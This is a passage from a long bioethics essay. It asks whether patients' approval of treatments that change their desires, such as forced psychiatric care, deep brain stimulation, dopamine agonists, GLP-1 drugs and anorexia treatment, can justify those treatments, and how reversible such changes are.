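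Researchers have variously asked whether the admission was needed, helpful, right or justified, and whether the patient was pleased about it. A patient can believe that they were dangerously ill and that the medication worked, but also that the police were wrong to drag them out of their house in handcuffs. In long interviews, some English patients said they had needed treatment but could have had it at home or during a shorter, voluntary stay. A single score would leave out part of what these patients thought.

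None of these questions covers whether the person endorses a changed desire. A man treated for mania may agree that he needed hospital and still miss wanting to write songs until four in the morning. To find out whether he endorses that change, someone would have to name it and ask him about it separately from the treatment.

### What later approval can justify

Alan Wertheimer, whose test for threats appeared earlier, considers a case in which many patients who refuse treatment later decide they needed it. In a passage that Gardner and colleagues quote, he argues that this suggests doctors may have been right not to give those refusals too much weight, but does not remove "the force of the earlier refusal". Later approval is evidence about how reliable the refusals were, but the patients who approve were still coerced.

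Wertheimer's argument works best as a guide to policy. A doctor deciding whether to commit someone can't know what that person will later think, and can only look at how earlier patients felt. In the American study, 39% of patients came to approve, so a doctor who committed a patient because "they'll agree with me in the end" would be wrong more often than right. Wertheimer required only that a "reasonable" number come to approve, and people will disagree about whether 39% is enough.

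The studies also leave out people who refused treatment and whose doctors accepted the refusal. Some may have got much worse and wished somebody had stepped in, while others may have recovered at home and been glad nobody did. Without asking them, researchers can't tell whether patients approve of treatment in particular or just tend to make peace with whatever happened to them.

Some philosophers have given later approval a bigger role. Eric Chwang defends the idea that consent might count even if it comes afterwards, and he credits Gerald Dworkin with suggesting it first. Dworkin was writing about parents. A father who makes his daughter go to school is betting that she will eventually see he was right, and Dworkin called her later agreement "future-oriented consent". Rosemary Carter developed the idea in 1977.

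The comparison with parents doesn't fit capable adults well. A seven-year-old can't yet make the decision about school, so her father isn't overruling a valid refusal. If later approval could turn forced treatment of a capable adult into treatment by consent, nobody would know whether the doctor had wronged the patient until the patient decided whether to approve, and some patients in Dublin changed their minds after deciding. Such a rule would also favor treatments that could themselves produce the approval.

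Gratitude does seem common among some groups. *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people*, a review, reports that many young people are later grateful for compulsory treatment, particularly if they had good relationships with their carers and the staff. It also reports that doctors don't usually accept gratitude as a justification for paternalism, though some writers would make an exception for anorexia.

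In the English study, patients who were more satisfied with their care in the first week were more likely to approve of the admission a year later. Later approval may therefore partly reflect whether the staff were kind and listened, which doesn't show that they were right to detain the patient.

### Deciding in advance

If an answer given after treatment comes too late to authorise it, people could answer beforehand. In a self-binding directive, a person who is well leaves written instructions to treat them later, even if they refuse at the time. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so he could listen to the Sirens, and told them to ignore him if he begged to be released.

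Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder has had three manic episodes. Each time she felt wonderful, turned down all help and spent her savings. While she is well, she and her psychiatrist write a directive that lists the early signs, such as sleeping three hours a night, and the treatment she wants when they appear. In her next episode, she says she has never felt better and refuses help. Her doctors check whether she has lost the capacity to decide about treatment, and if she has, they follow the directive.

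Self-binding directives differ from ordinary psychiatric advance directives in two ways, according to the German study *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*. The writer agrees in advance to involuntary admission or treatment, and cannot revoke the agreement during the kind of crisis it was written for. A member of the treatment team also signs the directive. Dutch law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008 (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023, *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*), but many other countries have no such law.

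The best evidence of what patients think comes from a 2017 online survey of the charity Bipolar UK's mailing list. In it, 932 people with bipolar disorder gave their views on a statement that would make doctors respect their care plan "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness". Of these, 77% thought it was definitely or probably a good idea, 13% were undecided and 10% were against.

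Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, then analysed the explanations written by 565 of the respondents, 82% of whom were in favour. The 77% from the full group is the better guide, because undecided people were less than half as likely as the others to give a usable explanation.

Among the supporters, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking. Several described becoming a different person. One wrote that they want to die only during depressive episodes, and that it would be unfair if doctors obeyed the depressed version of them and abandoned the plan. Another had already given staff permission to detain them and wrote that this "gives back the power to me".

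In the survey, people in favour were more likely than those against to have experienced involuntary detention (36% compared with 25%), which suggests that their enthusiasm does not come from inexperience of it. *Why have I not been told about this?*, an earlier report on the same survey, also linked interest in self-binding with past compulsory treatment and with trust in mental health services. It found that 88% of people wanted to plan their care before losing capacity, but 64% had never done so.

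Only about one in eighteen people on the mailing list completed the survey, and most of them were well-educated white British women. The question also began with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea, which may have nudged a few towards agreeing. The survey shows that many people with bipolar disorder want this option, but not what proportion do. It also asked about self-binding as an idea, and someone who likes the idea may feel differently when a nurse comes to inject them.

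### Can an earlier self rule a later one?

Of the 65 people who rejected self-binding directives in their written answers, 26 said their thinking when unwell was still valid. One wrote that "how a person is feeling in a crisis is valid". Another wrote that they enjoyed being manic, got a lot done and made important life changes, but expected that no psychiatrist would ever believe it.

Their cases raise a philosophical problem as well as a practical one. The woman writes the directive in one frame of mind, but when the nurses try to treat her she will be manic, and she will fight them because she doesn't want the treatment. People normally have the right to change their minds, and a patient who consented to an operation last month can still refuse it. It is not obvious why the woman's earlier wishes should override her later ones just because she wrote them down.

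The answer depends partly on her capacity. If the manic woman can no longer weigh up the decision, someone else will have to make it, guided either by her own earlier instructions or by a stranger's opinion of what is good for her. Her own instructions seem the better guide. But if she still has capacity, this argument fails. Some writers have proposed enforcing directives anyway, which would mean overruling a capable adult. Gergel and colleagues found that most respondents, whether for or against such directives, assumed that doctors would act only once the person had lost capacity.

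The other part of the answer is that manic episodes end. The woman who wrote the directive will recover in a few weeks, and she will have to live with the debts and apologise to her friends. A permanent change in desires is different. If Paul's new vampire had signed a request for a cure the week before the change, the person who signed it would never return to be grateful, and the contented vampire would have a much better case for tearing it up.

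Directives can also go out of date. One respondent pointed out that they might change their mind while well and forget to update the plan. Having directives expire after a year or two would reduce this problem. A few people worried about pressure from relatives or doctors while writing a directive, and one described a "very controlling" family. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* accepts that nobody can rule out such pressure, but argues that it would be wrong to deny everyone the option because of it. The psychiatrist could at least see the patient alone, as with consent to treatment.

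A man starting a dopamine agonist for Parkinson's disease might also want a directive. He could write that if he takes up gambling and says he is happy about it, his doctor should tell his wife and reduce the dose. But if the urge came, he would probably still have capacity, so his doctor could not lower the dose against his will. The directive would still give the doctor permission to talk to his wife, and it would record what he thought of gambling before he wanted to do it.

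### Asking during the change

Patients can also give their opinion while the treatment is affecting them. In one Dutch case, the patient's answer seemed likely to depend on which state he was in when his doctors asked.

Deep brain stimulation eases the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by passing a current through electrodes in the brain. The electrodes are permanent, but doctors can adjust the current or turn it off. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old man who became manic after three years with a stimulator. He behaved chaotically, had grand ideas about himself and ran up serious debts. A mood stabiliser did not help. Changing the settings restored his insight and judgement, but made his Parkinson's symptoms so bad that he could not leave his bed.

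Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, describe a man treated with deep brain stimulation. As his disease progressed, the range between too little current and too much narrowed until no setting let him both move and think clearly. He could live in a nursing home, clear-headed but unable to get up, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move about and do everyday things for himself.

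His doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off, because they considered him competent to decide only then. He chose the stimulation, and they had him legally committed to a long-stay ward in a psychiatric hospital, as he wished.

The doctors had good reason to ask him while the stimulation was off. With it on, he would probably have wanted to keep it on, but he would have been too ill for them to rely on his answer. His mind was clear when they asked, but he was not an impartial judge, because he was lying in bed unable to move and almost anyone in that position would give enormous weight to moving again. A man who had been walking around for a month might have worried more about his debts and his family.

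It is also unclear what he endorsed. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggested that he may have felt more like himself when manic. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls this speculative because it rests on Kraemer's reading of the case, not on anything the patient said. He may have accepted mania only so that he could get out of bed. In that case, he chose the mental change without welcoming it. His doctors could have found out by asking whether he would still want the stimulation if it did nothing for his movement.

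His decision partly resembles a self-binding directive, because he agreed while competent to be committed once he no longer was. But he chose to become manic, while the woman with bipolar disorder uses her directive to get out of mania. Anyone who thinks the clear-headed self should decide has to accept both choices, even if his is harder to watch.

### When the answers disagree

Meier and D’Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, propose that when a patient with a stimulator has to decide about some other treatment, doctors offer to ask twice, once with the device on and once with it off. A patient who lacks capacity in one state may have it in the other. If they have it in both, the doctors can check whether the answers match.

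In one invented example, Ruth has a stimulator for Parkinson's disease and has just learned that she has bowel cancer. She can choose a simple operation that would make her more comfortable or a harder one that might remove the cancer. The stimulator lowers her mood, and she can't face the harder operation while it is on. When it is off, she feels she could manage the operation. She has the capacity to decide both times, so neither answer can be dismissed as incompetent.

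Meier and D’Sa describe five ways to proceed when the answers differ.

- Doctors can follow the answer the patient gives in their usual state. That is the state they will probably live in afterwards, unless the settings have to change.
- They can follow the latest answer, as the law does now for patients with capacity. It leaves the most time to think, but the latest answer may come from a state in which the patient has spent only an afternoon.
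- They can follow the earliest answer, which would require a new law and leaves the least time to think.
- They can write down the patient's reasons in each state and show them to the patient in the other. This takes many hours and may produce the fullest picture.
- They can look for a different treatment plan that the patient would choose in both states, if there is one.

They do not say which method is best, because the choice depends on disputed ideas about what makes a preference a person's own. The fourth method looks most useful for Ruth. If she reads, with the stimulator on, that she felt able to cope with the harder operation when it was off, she may realise that her low mood is affecting her decision. She may also disagree with what she said. Meier and D'Sa point out that she has no neutral state from which to judge between the two answers, since the current is always either on or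 off.

The same approach is harder with drugs, many of which take days or weeks to leave the body. Sometimes it happens by accident, as when surgery interrupted the 64-year-old woman's tirzepatide. If her doctors had asked her about the drug just before the operation, she might not have mentioned her loss of drive.

A clinician can offer these checks but not require them. A patient who has capacity may refuse to have the stimulator switched off and still keep the right to decide. If the stimulator treats a psychiatric illness, switching it off could bring back severe distress or put the patient in danger, and asking them again while it is off may not be worth that risk.

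### What each answer can and cannot show

| When the person answers | What the answer can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | Whether they agreed to it, and which desires they wanted to have | How they will feel once they are living with it |
| Before, in a self-binding directive | How they want doctors to respond if they later refuse | Whether they have since changed their mind, or that doctors may overrule them while they have capacity |
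| During the change | What it is like to live with, and whether they want it to go on | Whether they would say the same without the treatment |
| During, with the effect on and then off | Whether their answer depends on the treatment | Which answer to follow if the two differ |
| Weeks or months afterwards | Whether they now think that the treatment was needed | That they consented at the time, or that they will still approve in a year |
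| A year or more afterwards | Whether their approval has lasted | What the people who dropped out think, or whether refusing would have turned out as well |

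## When the treatment itself produced the approval

Suppose a retired accountant called Walter has Parkinson's disease. All his life he has said that people gamble because they can't work out the odds. His doctor prescribes a dopamine agonist, and a year later Walter plays online poker most evenings and has lost several thousand pounds. He says that he used to be a bore and has never had so much fun. When his doctor asks whether he approves of the change, he thinks about it for a week and says yes.

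Walter endorses his new desire, but the drug may have both given him the urge to gamble and softened his opinion of gambling. If so, his approval is another effect of the drug, and his doctor can learn very little from it about whether the change was good for him. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, argues more generally that appealing to higher-order desires can never guarantee that a choice is autonomous, since those desires may come from indoctrination or manipulation.

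This objection is weaker if Walter changed his mind about poker because he played it and enjoyed it, which is how people often come to approve of opera or camping. The drug would then have caused his approval only indirectly, through an experience he could judge for himself. But he would probably give his doctor the same answer if the drug had caused his approval directly.

### Why a second-order desire should count for more

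The objection would matter less if second-order desires had some authority of their own. Peeters points out in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt treated these desires as "higher" in two senses: they are about other desires, and they count for more. But being about other desires doesn't explain why they should count for more. A smoker's wish to be rid of a craving is one more desire, and a critic Peeters quotes calls the special treatment of such wishes "glaring favouritism".

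Gary Watson raised a related problem in *Free Agency* (1975). If a craving needs the approval of a second-order desire before it counts as the smoker's own, that second-order desire seems to need approval from a third-order one, and so on forever. Watson proposed looking instead at what people value, meaning what they judge worth doing. But he later accepted that people can freely do things they don't think best. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Frankfurt II* explains that people may do such things because they're fun or thrilling.

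Frankfurt tried to stop the regress by comparing it to checking a sum. Someone who keeps getting the same total will eventually stop, confident that another check would agree. Similarly, a person can commit to a desire so decisively that there is no point in asking about the higher levels. The comparison is less helpful when something may have affected the person's judgement, because someone with a faulty calculator can check a sum ten times and get the same wrong total.

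Frankfurt later relied on "satisfaction", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes as an absence of "restlessness or resistance". This stops the regress because a satisfied person doesn't need to form any further desire. But a drug could make someone contented as easily as it could make them want to gamble, and Walter isn't restless at all.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains that, on theories of this kind, it doesn't matter where a person's higher-order attitudes came from or whether they are sensible. Frankfurt accepted this when he wrote about the willing addict whom someone else had deliberately addicted. Philosophers who reject it have mostly tried to add a condition about how the approval arose.

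### Looking at how the approval arose

Gerald Dworkin, who wrote about "future-oriented consent", also required "procedural independence", meaning that a person's approval counts only if nobody produced it by a method that undermines their ability to reflect. Hypnosis and deception would fail this test, while a good education would pass because it improves that ability. Because only the method matters, a person could autonomously decide to join a strict religious order.

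Whether Walter passes depends on what the drug did to his thinking. His ability to reflect may be intact if he can still work out his expected losses and take his wife's worries seriously, but it probably isn't if he dismisses every figure she shows him. Applying this test requires a way to tell damage from improvement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that theories which merely stipulate that some influences "interfere" with a person's thinking don't make clear why those influences are a threat and others are not.

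John Christman's test for whether a desire is autonomous depends on the person's own attitude to how it developed. Alfred Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993) quotes the original version, in which a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention. Christman also required that nothing prevent the person from reflecting on themselves, and that they be minimally rational and not deceiving themselves. He later asked whether the person would feel alienated from the desire once they understood how they came to have it.

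Suppose the doctor tells Walter that many other patients took up gambling after starting the same drug. Walter might be horrified, because he thought he had discovered something about himself. Christman's test would then reveal a problem that simply asking him whether he approves of his gambling would not. But Walter might also say he doesn't care where a good thing comes from. If the drug has relaxed his standards, it may also have relaxed the ones he uses to judge the causes of his desires.

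The doctor could avoid this by asking what Walter would have said before he took the drug. The old Walter would have objected. But a devout 18-year-old might also object to a university course if she knew she would lose her faith there, and few people would conclude that her later views aren't her own. Christman's test is also demanding. He acknowledges in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* that requirements like his seem to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve.

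Mele's best-known example concerns two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works very hard because, over many years, she came to value philosophy above almost everything. Beth is just as talented, but she has other interests and publishes less. Their dean wants more publications, so he has brainwashers study Ann and secretly give Beth the same values overnight, removing any that would compete with them. Beth wakes up eager to work. The change surprises her, but she thinks it over and endorses it wholeheartedly.

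Mele thought that Ann was autonomous in her devotion to philosophy and that Beth was not. Since the two women now have the same values and endorse them equally, the difference must be in their histories. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to control her own mental life and left her with values she can't realistically get rid of.

Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023) describe the choice this leaves in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a paper about online recommendation software. On theories that consider only a person's present state, Beth has to count as autonomous. Theories that consider a person's history need a non-arbitrary way to distinguish causes that undermine autonomy from ordinary influences, which is hard to find.

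Walter's case falls between Ann's and Beth's. The drug bypassed his judgement when it gave him the urge to gamble, but he may have used his judgement when he decided that poker was a good way to spend an evening. He had agreed to take the drug, though not to become a gambler. Consent matters because bypassing someone's judgement with a drug is much less troubling when they asked for it, as a woman does when she takes semaglutide to lose a craving.

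### Wanting only what is available

People can also come to approve of a situation because they have no alternative. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster took the idea from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster thought this usually happens without the person noticing, and contrasted it with deliberately learning to be content with what one can have. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have used the idea to argue that governments should not measure how well people are doing by their satisfaction alone, since someone who has been poor or oppressed all her life may have stopped hoping for more.

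Suppose Walter loved walking in the hills before he became ill. He now has trouble with stairs, and says that hills are overrated and poker is better. His doctor could ask him to imagine a treatment that would let him walk ten miles again. If he says he would be back in the hills within a month, he probably thinks less of them now because he can't get there. If he says he would stay at home, the test is less informative, because he may have lost interest for good reasons or may have got so used to his limits that he no longer takes the idea of walking there seriously.

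Outsiders can misuse the idea to dismiss anyone who has made peace with a misfortune. The paralysed patients Caplan described, who later felt better about their lives, had also adapted to having fewer options, and it would be insulting to tell them that their contentment doesn't count. Their approval is more convincing if they have found other things they care about, such as a job or a new friend, than if they have only stopped missing what they lost. When somebody is wrongly withholding an option, the best response is to provide it and then ask the person who was denied it again.

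### Anorexia and the true self

Anorexia nervosa is an eating disorder in which people intensely fear gaining weight and severely restrict what they eat, sometimes until they die. Psychiatrists call it "egosyntonic". In *Medical Paternalism, Anorexia Nervosa, and the Problem of Pathological Values*, Evans defines this as meaning that patients endorse their symptoms on reflection and find them consistent with their goals and values. The illness raises the same problem as a treatment that produces the patient's approval of it, because whatever made the patient want to be thin may also have made her approve of wanting it.

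Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and Anne Stewart interviewed a small group of young women with anorexia and tested them with the MacArthur treatment interview. *Affect, Values and Problems Assessing Decision-Making Capacity* (Hawkins, 2023) reports that all of them counted as competent on the test, although two clearly lacked appreciation. One said death would be better than gaining weight. *Appreciating Anorexia* (Grisso and Appelbaum, 2006) reports that most of the patients understood their illness and could reason about treatment, but some said they would rather die than lose their identity or feel disgusting.

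Elzakkers and colleagues found more problems with capacity in a larger study of 70 women who had been ill for an average of nearly nine years. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* reports that clinicians judged most of the women (46) to have full capacity.

Many patients with anorexia are less sure that they approve of it than the word "egosyntonic" suggests. The Hastings Center's *Study of Women with Anorexia Nervosa Finds Inner Conflicts* (2011) reports on another set of interviews, with 29 women, in which patients struggled over whether the illness was separate from their real self or part of it. All eight patients studied in *How well does Anorexia Nervosa fit with personal values?* saw anorexia as an expression of their principles, but seven also saw it as sabotaging their values.

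Tan and her colleagues suggested that some of these patients may lack competence because they hold "pathological values", which come from the disorder and are not truly their own. In *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa*, a questionnaire survey, 72% of respondents agreed that refusing treatment is due to the anorexia and does not fully reflect the patient's true wishes. Hill Dickinson's *Anorexia nervosa and capacity* describes a 2023 English case in which a judge found that a woman called "Beatrice" lacked capacity to decide about food, even though she knew she would certainly die if she kept eating 260 calories a day.

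Critics reply that doctors are supposed to judge how patients decide, not what they value. *The ability to value* argues that doctors break this rule when they find a patient incapable because of what she values. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports the complaint that some assessments are circular, because they presume incapacity from the anorexia itself. Evans points out that psychiatrists themselves labelled these values "pathological", which makes the label a poor justification for overruling patients.

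Evans compares these patients to a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion. In both cases, a legally competent adult would rather die than give up something central to how they see themselves. Samuel Director's *Of Blood Transfusions and Feeding Tubes* (2021) argues that people with anorexia can validly refuse food even when it would save their lives. Others find the comparison unconvincing because anorexia, unlike a religion, is an illness known to impair people's decisions.

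It can also be impossible to separate the patient's own values from those of the illness. Tarasenko-Struc's *The Thin End of the Wedge?* describes "E", a 34-year-old woman who has idolised thin women, including her mother, since adolescence. After she developed anorexia, she gradually gave up tennis, travel and most of her relationships. Her doctor warns her that she will die within a year without psychotherapy, and she replies that she can't imagine life without anorexia. E valued thinness before she became ill, so the illness may have strengthened a value she would have had anyway.

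Hawkins tries to avoid the question of whose values they are. She would keep the four usual abilities, but would also find a patient incapable if two conditions are both met. There must be good evidence that the patient is making a serious mistake about their interests, as the patient would experience them. The patient must also have a condition known to make such mistakes more likely. Her invented patient Terence, who has been ill for two years and has a good chance of recovery, would meet both conditions if he were starving himself to death. Someone who has been ill for decades, with little hope of recovery and a poor quality of life, might not.

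Tarasenko-Struc objects that these conditions could also cover a smoker who keeps refusing help to quit. Hawkins can partly answer this because her concern is with irrevocable mistakes, and the smoker can accept help next month. Her proposal still requires doctors to predict whether a patient would be glad to be alive, which they may get wrong.

It is better to start with the conflicts that patients report. If a patient wants both to be thin and to go to university, a doctor can ask how she plans to do both, without telling her that the first wish isn't really hers. This won't work for E, who has given up almost everything else. Anyone who would feed her by force has to justify overruling her, and can't do that by claiming that she secretly wants to eat.

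Treatment can affect the patient's judgement too. *Externalizing your eating disorder* (Voswinkel, Rijkers and colleagues, 2021) explains that an important part of therapy is helping patients to see anorexia as an external influence, because many see it as part of their identity. A patient who recovers and says "it was the illness talking" may have discovered something true about herself, or she may have learned to describe herself as her therapists do. So the objection also applies to former patients who are grateful that doctors treated them by force.

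### Education, love and recovery

Defenders of endorsement can reply that almost everything worthwhile changes a person's judgement. Students learn what makes an argument good, and new parents come to care less about their careers. John, the drinker who once thought sober life would be empty, now judges it after eleven years sober. If approval were worthless whenever the same cause had changed both the desire and the judgement, these people's approval of their own changes would be worthless too.

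This reply shows that approval can't be dismissed just because the treatment caused both it and the change. Approval is unreliable if the person would have given it no matter how the change turned out. For example, a drug that made people pleased with everything would make them pleased even with a ruined marriage. John's approval, by contrast, seems to depend on how his life has gone. If he had been sober but miserable for those eleven years, he would probably have said so.

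Doctors usually can't test directly whether a treatment produced the patient's approval, so they have to look for signs. One is whether the process would still work if the person knew about it. A teacher can explain what she is trying to do and her pupils will still learn, whereas the dean had to hide his plan from Beth. But disclosure doesn't always help. Walter's doctor can tell him all about dopamine, and he will still want to play poker. Secrecy can also be harmless, as when parents read to a child every night without mentioning that they hope she will grow up to love books.

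Another sign is whether the changed person is still open to reasons. A good education leaves students better able to criticise their teachers, and recovery from starvation can have a similar effect, since malnutrition can make it harder to concentrate and think clearly. Some of Tan's patients could discuss their options well, yet valued thinness so much that no argument could have outweighed it. But Beth might be as open to argument as Ann, even though the brainwashers wronged her. Love can also fail this test, because a father doesn't love his daughter less when someone proves that other children are better behaved.

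It also helps to ask whose interest the change serves, though the answer doesn't settle whether the change was acceptable. The dean wanted publications, while a good teacher mainly wants her pupils to do well. But a company can profit from a drug that greatly helps patients, and brainwashers who only wanted Beth to be happier would still have had no right to change her. In anorexia, the patient and her doctors disagree about what is in her interest, so applying this test requires first taking a side.

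Walter's doctor told him about the drug's effects and had nothing to gain from his gambling, so the main uncertainty is whether he is still open to reasons. She could ask him how much money he would have to lose, or how many evenings he would have to spend away from his family, to be convinced he had been wrong about poker. His approval deserves more trust if he can name a limit and changes his mind when he reaches it. If he raises the limit instead, his approval probably has little to do with how the poker is going.

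## What can be undone, and by whom

Walter's doctor may never find out how much of his approval came from the drug. His treatment is reversible in only some senses of the word, so she could be wrong to conclude that the source of his approval hardly matters just because he can always stop taking the drug.

### Four questions behind one word

1. Does the cause stop when the treatment stops? Most dopamine agonists leave the body within a few days of the last dose.
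2. Do the old desires return? In the French study that followed Parkinson's patients for several years, gambling and similar problems gradually went away in people who came off the drug.
3. Can anyone repair the consequences? Walter has lost several thousand pounds, and a new prescription won't bring the money back. His wife may not trust him with a bank card for years.
4. Is the changed person able and willing to go back? Walter enjoys poker and sees no reason to. He might also find it hard. When Christina Rabinak and Melissa Nirenberg (2010) studied 26 patients who came off these drugs, five had withdrawal symptoms such as panic and depression, and all five had developed compulsive behaviours during treatment.

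Pugh calls changes that a person can control reversible in a "full-blooded" sense, but even this stronger sense doesn't require the person to be willing to reverse them. Walter has a good deal of control over whether he keeps taking the drug, and he is choosing to continue.

### Tablets, injections and implants

| Treatment | How the patient can stop | How long the direct effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
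| Naltrexone tablet | Leave out the next tablet | About a day at the usual dose, up to three days at higher doses |
| Naltrexone injection | Refuse the next injection | About a month |
| Naltrexone implant | Wait, or have a minor operation | Two to six months, depending on the product |
| Methadone or buprenorphine | Reduce the dose over weeks or months | A day or more, followed by withdrawal if the patient stops suddenly |
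| Semaglutide injection | Skip the next injection | Up to about five weeks |
| Deep brain stimulation | Turn off the current | Minutes to hours for most effects |

Naltrexone causes no physical dependence, so a drinker can stop taking the tablets without going into withdrawal. But for people addicted to opioids, being able to stop so easily is a serious weakness of the treatment. In a Russian trial led by Evgeny Krupitsky (2012), 306 patients received a naltrexone implant, naltrexone tablets or only placebos. After six months, 53% of the implant group were still in treatment and had not relapsed, compared with 16% of those on tablets and 11% of those on placebo. The tablets did little better than placebo, probably because many patients stopped taking them.

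A treatment that is easy to stop favors whichever desire is strongest at the moment. A man may want to stay off heroin on Monday but want to use it on Friday. If he takes tablets, he can act on Friday's desire by skipping a dose or two. With the monthly injection, that desire would have to last until the effect wore off. The injection works like a small self-binding directive, except that no doctor has to overrule him on Friday, because the drug is already in his body.

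It also stops him from changing his mind for good reasons. If he breaks his leg in the second week, ordinary doses of opioid painkillers will do little for the pain, and doctors can't easily remove the injection, though a surgeon can usually remove an implant under local anaesthetic. Whichever form he uses, he needs a warning about the risk of overdose once the effect ends and his tolerance has gone.

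### Methadone and buprenorphine

People who take methadone or buprenorphine every day become physically dependent, and stopping suddenly can cause weeks of cramps, sweating and sleeplessness. Reducing the dose slowly makes these symptoms milder.

The original addiction often returns even when patients come off their treatment medicine carefully. Roger Weiss and colleagues (2011) gave buprenorphine, combined with naloxone, to 360 people addicted to prescription painkillers. After twelve weeks, 49% were using no other opioids or almost none. Eight weeks after they finished coming off the medicine, only 9% were doing as well.

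Leaving treatment can also be dangerous. Luis Sordo and colleagues (2017) pooled studies from several countries and found about 11 deaths a year per 1,000 people on methadone and 36 per 1,000 who had left it. For buprenorphine, the figures were about 4 and 10. People who leave may have been at greater risk anyway, but loss of tolerance probably explains some of the difference.

For these patients, undoing the change would mean wanting heroin again, which few of them ask for. A woman who says she wants to come off methadone may mostly want to stop queuing at a pharmacy every morning. Her clinic could let her take doses home or offer her a monthly buprenorphine injection, and she would still have a medicine that holds off her craving.

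### Hunger and weight after GLP-1 drugs

*GLP-1 Receptor Agonists and Weight Loss* (Rutigliani, Cross and colleagues, 2026) gives half-lives (the time it takes for the amount of a drug in the body to fall by half) of about 13 hours for liraglutide, five days for tirzepatide and a week for semaglutide. About 3% of a drug is left after five half-lives, so liraglutide is almost gone in three days and semaglutide in about five weeks.

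Hunger usually comes back when people stop taking tirzepatide. *Miracle and/or Minefield?* (Presskreischer, Meehan and colleagues, 2026) summarises interviews with Japanese patients who had completed a trial of the drug. Of these patients, 65.5% said they again had trouble controlling their appetite, though 51.7% had kept some changes, such as wanting less greasy food. These answers rely on memory, and the interview guide, published with Shingaki's *Patient Experience With Tirzepatide and Bodyweight Management* (2026), includes instructions to help participants remember because treatment had ended one to two years earlier.

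Presskreischer and colleagues also describe a 27-year-old woman with binge-eating disorder whose supply of semaglutide ran out. Her score on a binge-eating scale had dropped from 39 to 3 within four weeks of starting the drug. During a month without it, the score rose to 41. She then took it whenever she could get it, and at her last follow-up she scored 4.

Old desires don't always return when the drug stops. In one case, a teenage girl with no previous diagnosis of an eating disorder took semaglutide because of concerns about her weight. She was hospitalized with atypical anorexia and a dangerously slow heartbeat, and kept losing weight after she stopped taking the drug. One case can't show that semaglutide caused her illness, but it does show why doctors shouldn't assume that stopping the drug will restore a patient's appetite.

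Some desires return while the patient is still taking the drug. Rutigliani and colleagues cite a study of dulaglutide, another weekly GLP-1 drug, in which appetite was back at its starting level after three months. The drop in appetite was temporary, but nobody controlled when it ended.

Researchers have much better data on weight. *Weight regain and cardiometabolic effects after withdrawal of semaglutide* (Wilding, Batterham and colleagues, 2022) followed 327 people for a year after the STEP 1 trial. Those on semaglutide had lost 17.3% of their body weight in 68 weeks. A year after stopping the drug and the accompanying diet and exercise counselling, they had regained 11.6 percentage points, about two thirds of the loss. Almost half still weighed at least 5% less than when they started. The researchers did not report appetite, so the regain is only indirect evidence about what people wanted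 to eat.

Two reviews from 2026 disagree about what happens after people stop taking weight-loss medication. West, Scragg and colleagues (2026), in *Weight regain after cessation of medication for weight management*, estimate that people who stop semaglutide or tirzepatide regain about 0.8 kg a month. At that rate, they would be back at their starting weight in about a year and a half.

Budini, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory of weight regain after cessation of GLP-1 receptor agonists*, fitted a curve to six trials. In their model, the share of lost weight regained *t* weeks after stopping the drug is *A*(1 − e^(−*kt*)), where *A* is the share eventually regained and *k* sets the speed. They estimated *A* at 75.3% and *k* at 0.0302 per week. On this curve, someone who had lost 20 kg would regain about 8 kg in six months, 12 kg in a year, and 15 kg eventually.

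Both reviews estimate that patients regain roughly 60 to 70% of the weight they lost in the first year after stopping treatment. Neither had data beyond a year for the newer drugs, so nobody yet knows whether the average patient keeps a quarter of the weight loss or none of it.

Even less is known about alcohol. Singh and Das point out that no randomised trial has shown a lasting benefit for drinking after treatment ends. The randomised trials that Altami, Alabdulrahim and Alfayez (2026) reviewed in *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Alcohol Use Outcomes* lasted only 9 to 26 weeks. Woo, Zhu and colleagues' *GLP-1 Receptor Agonists for Treating Alcohol Use Disorder* (2026) offers a hint from rats. Both sexes drank less on dulaglutide, but only the males kept drinking less after it stopped. Anyone who takes a GLP-1 drug to control their drinking should have a plan in case the craving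 returns.

### Switching off a brain stimulator

Deep brain stimulation requires surgery to start but can be turned off in a moment. Meier and D'Sa explain that most of the effects come from the current and can take up to a few hours to fade. The electrodes also leave scars in the brain that are probably permanent. Removing the device requires more surgery, though surgeons have done it. *Removing and reimplanting deep brain stimulation therapy devices in resistant OCD* describes a patient who received a second device after the first failed to help.

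Some effects of deep brain stimulation persist after the current is turned off. Pugh cites patients with movement disorders who kept some of their improvement when doctors turned off the stimulation after more than four and a half years. An earlier study had found no such effect after six months. Two patients treated for chronic pain developed epilepsy. An animal experiment, *Exploratory study of the long-term footprint of deep brain stimulation*, found that lasting changes depended on where the electrodes were. In one reward region, brain activity changed even in animals that had received electrodes but no current.

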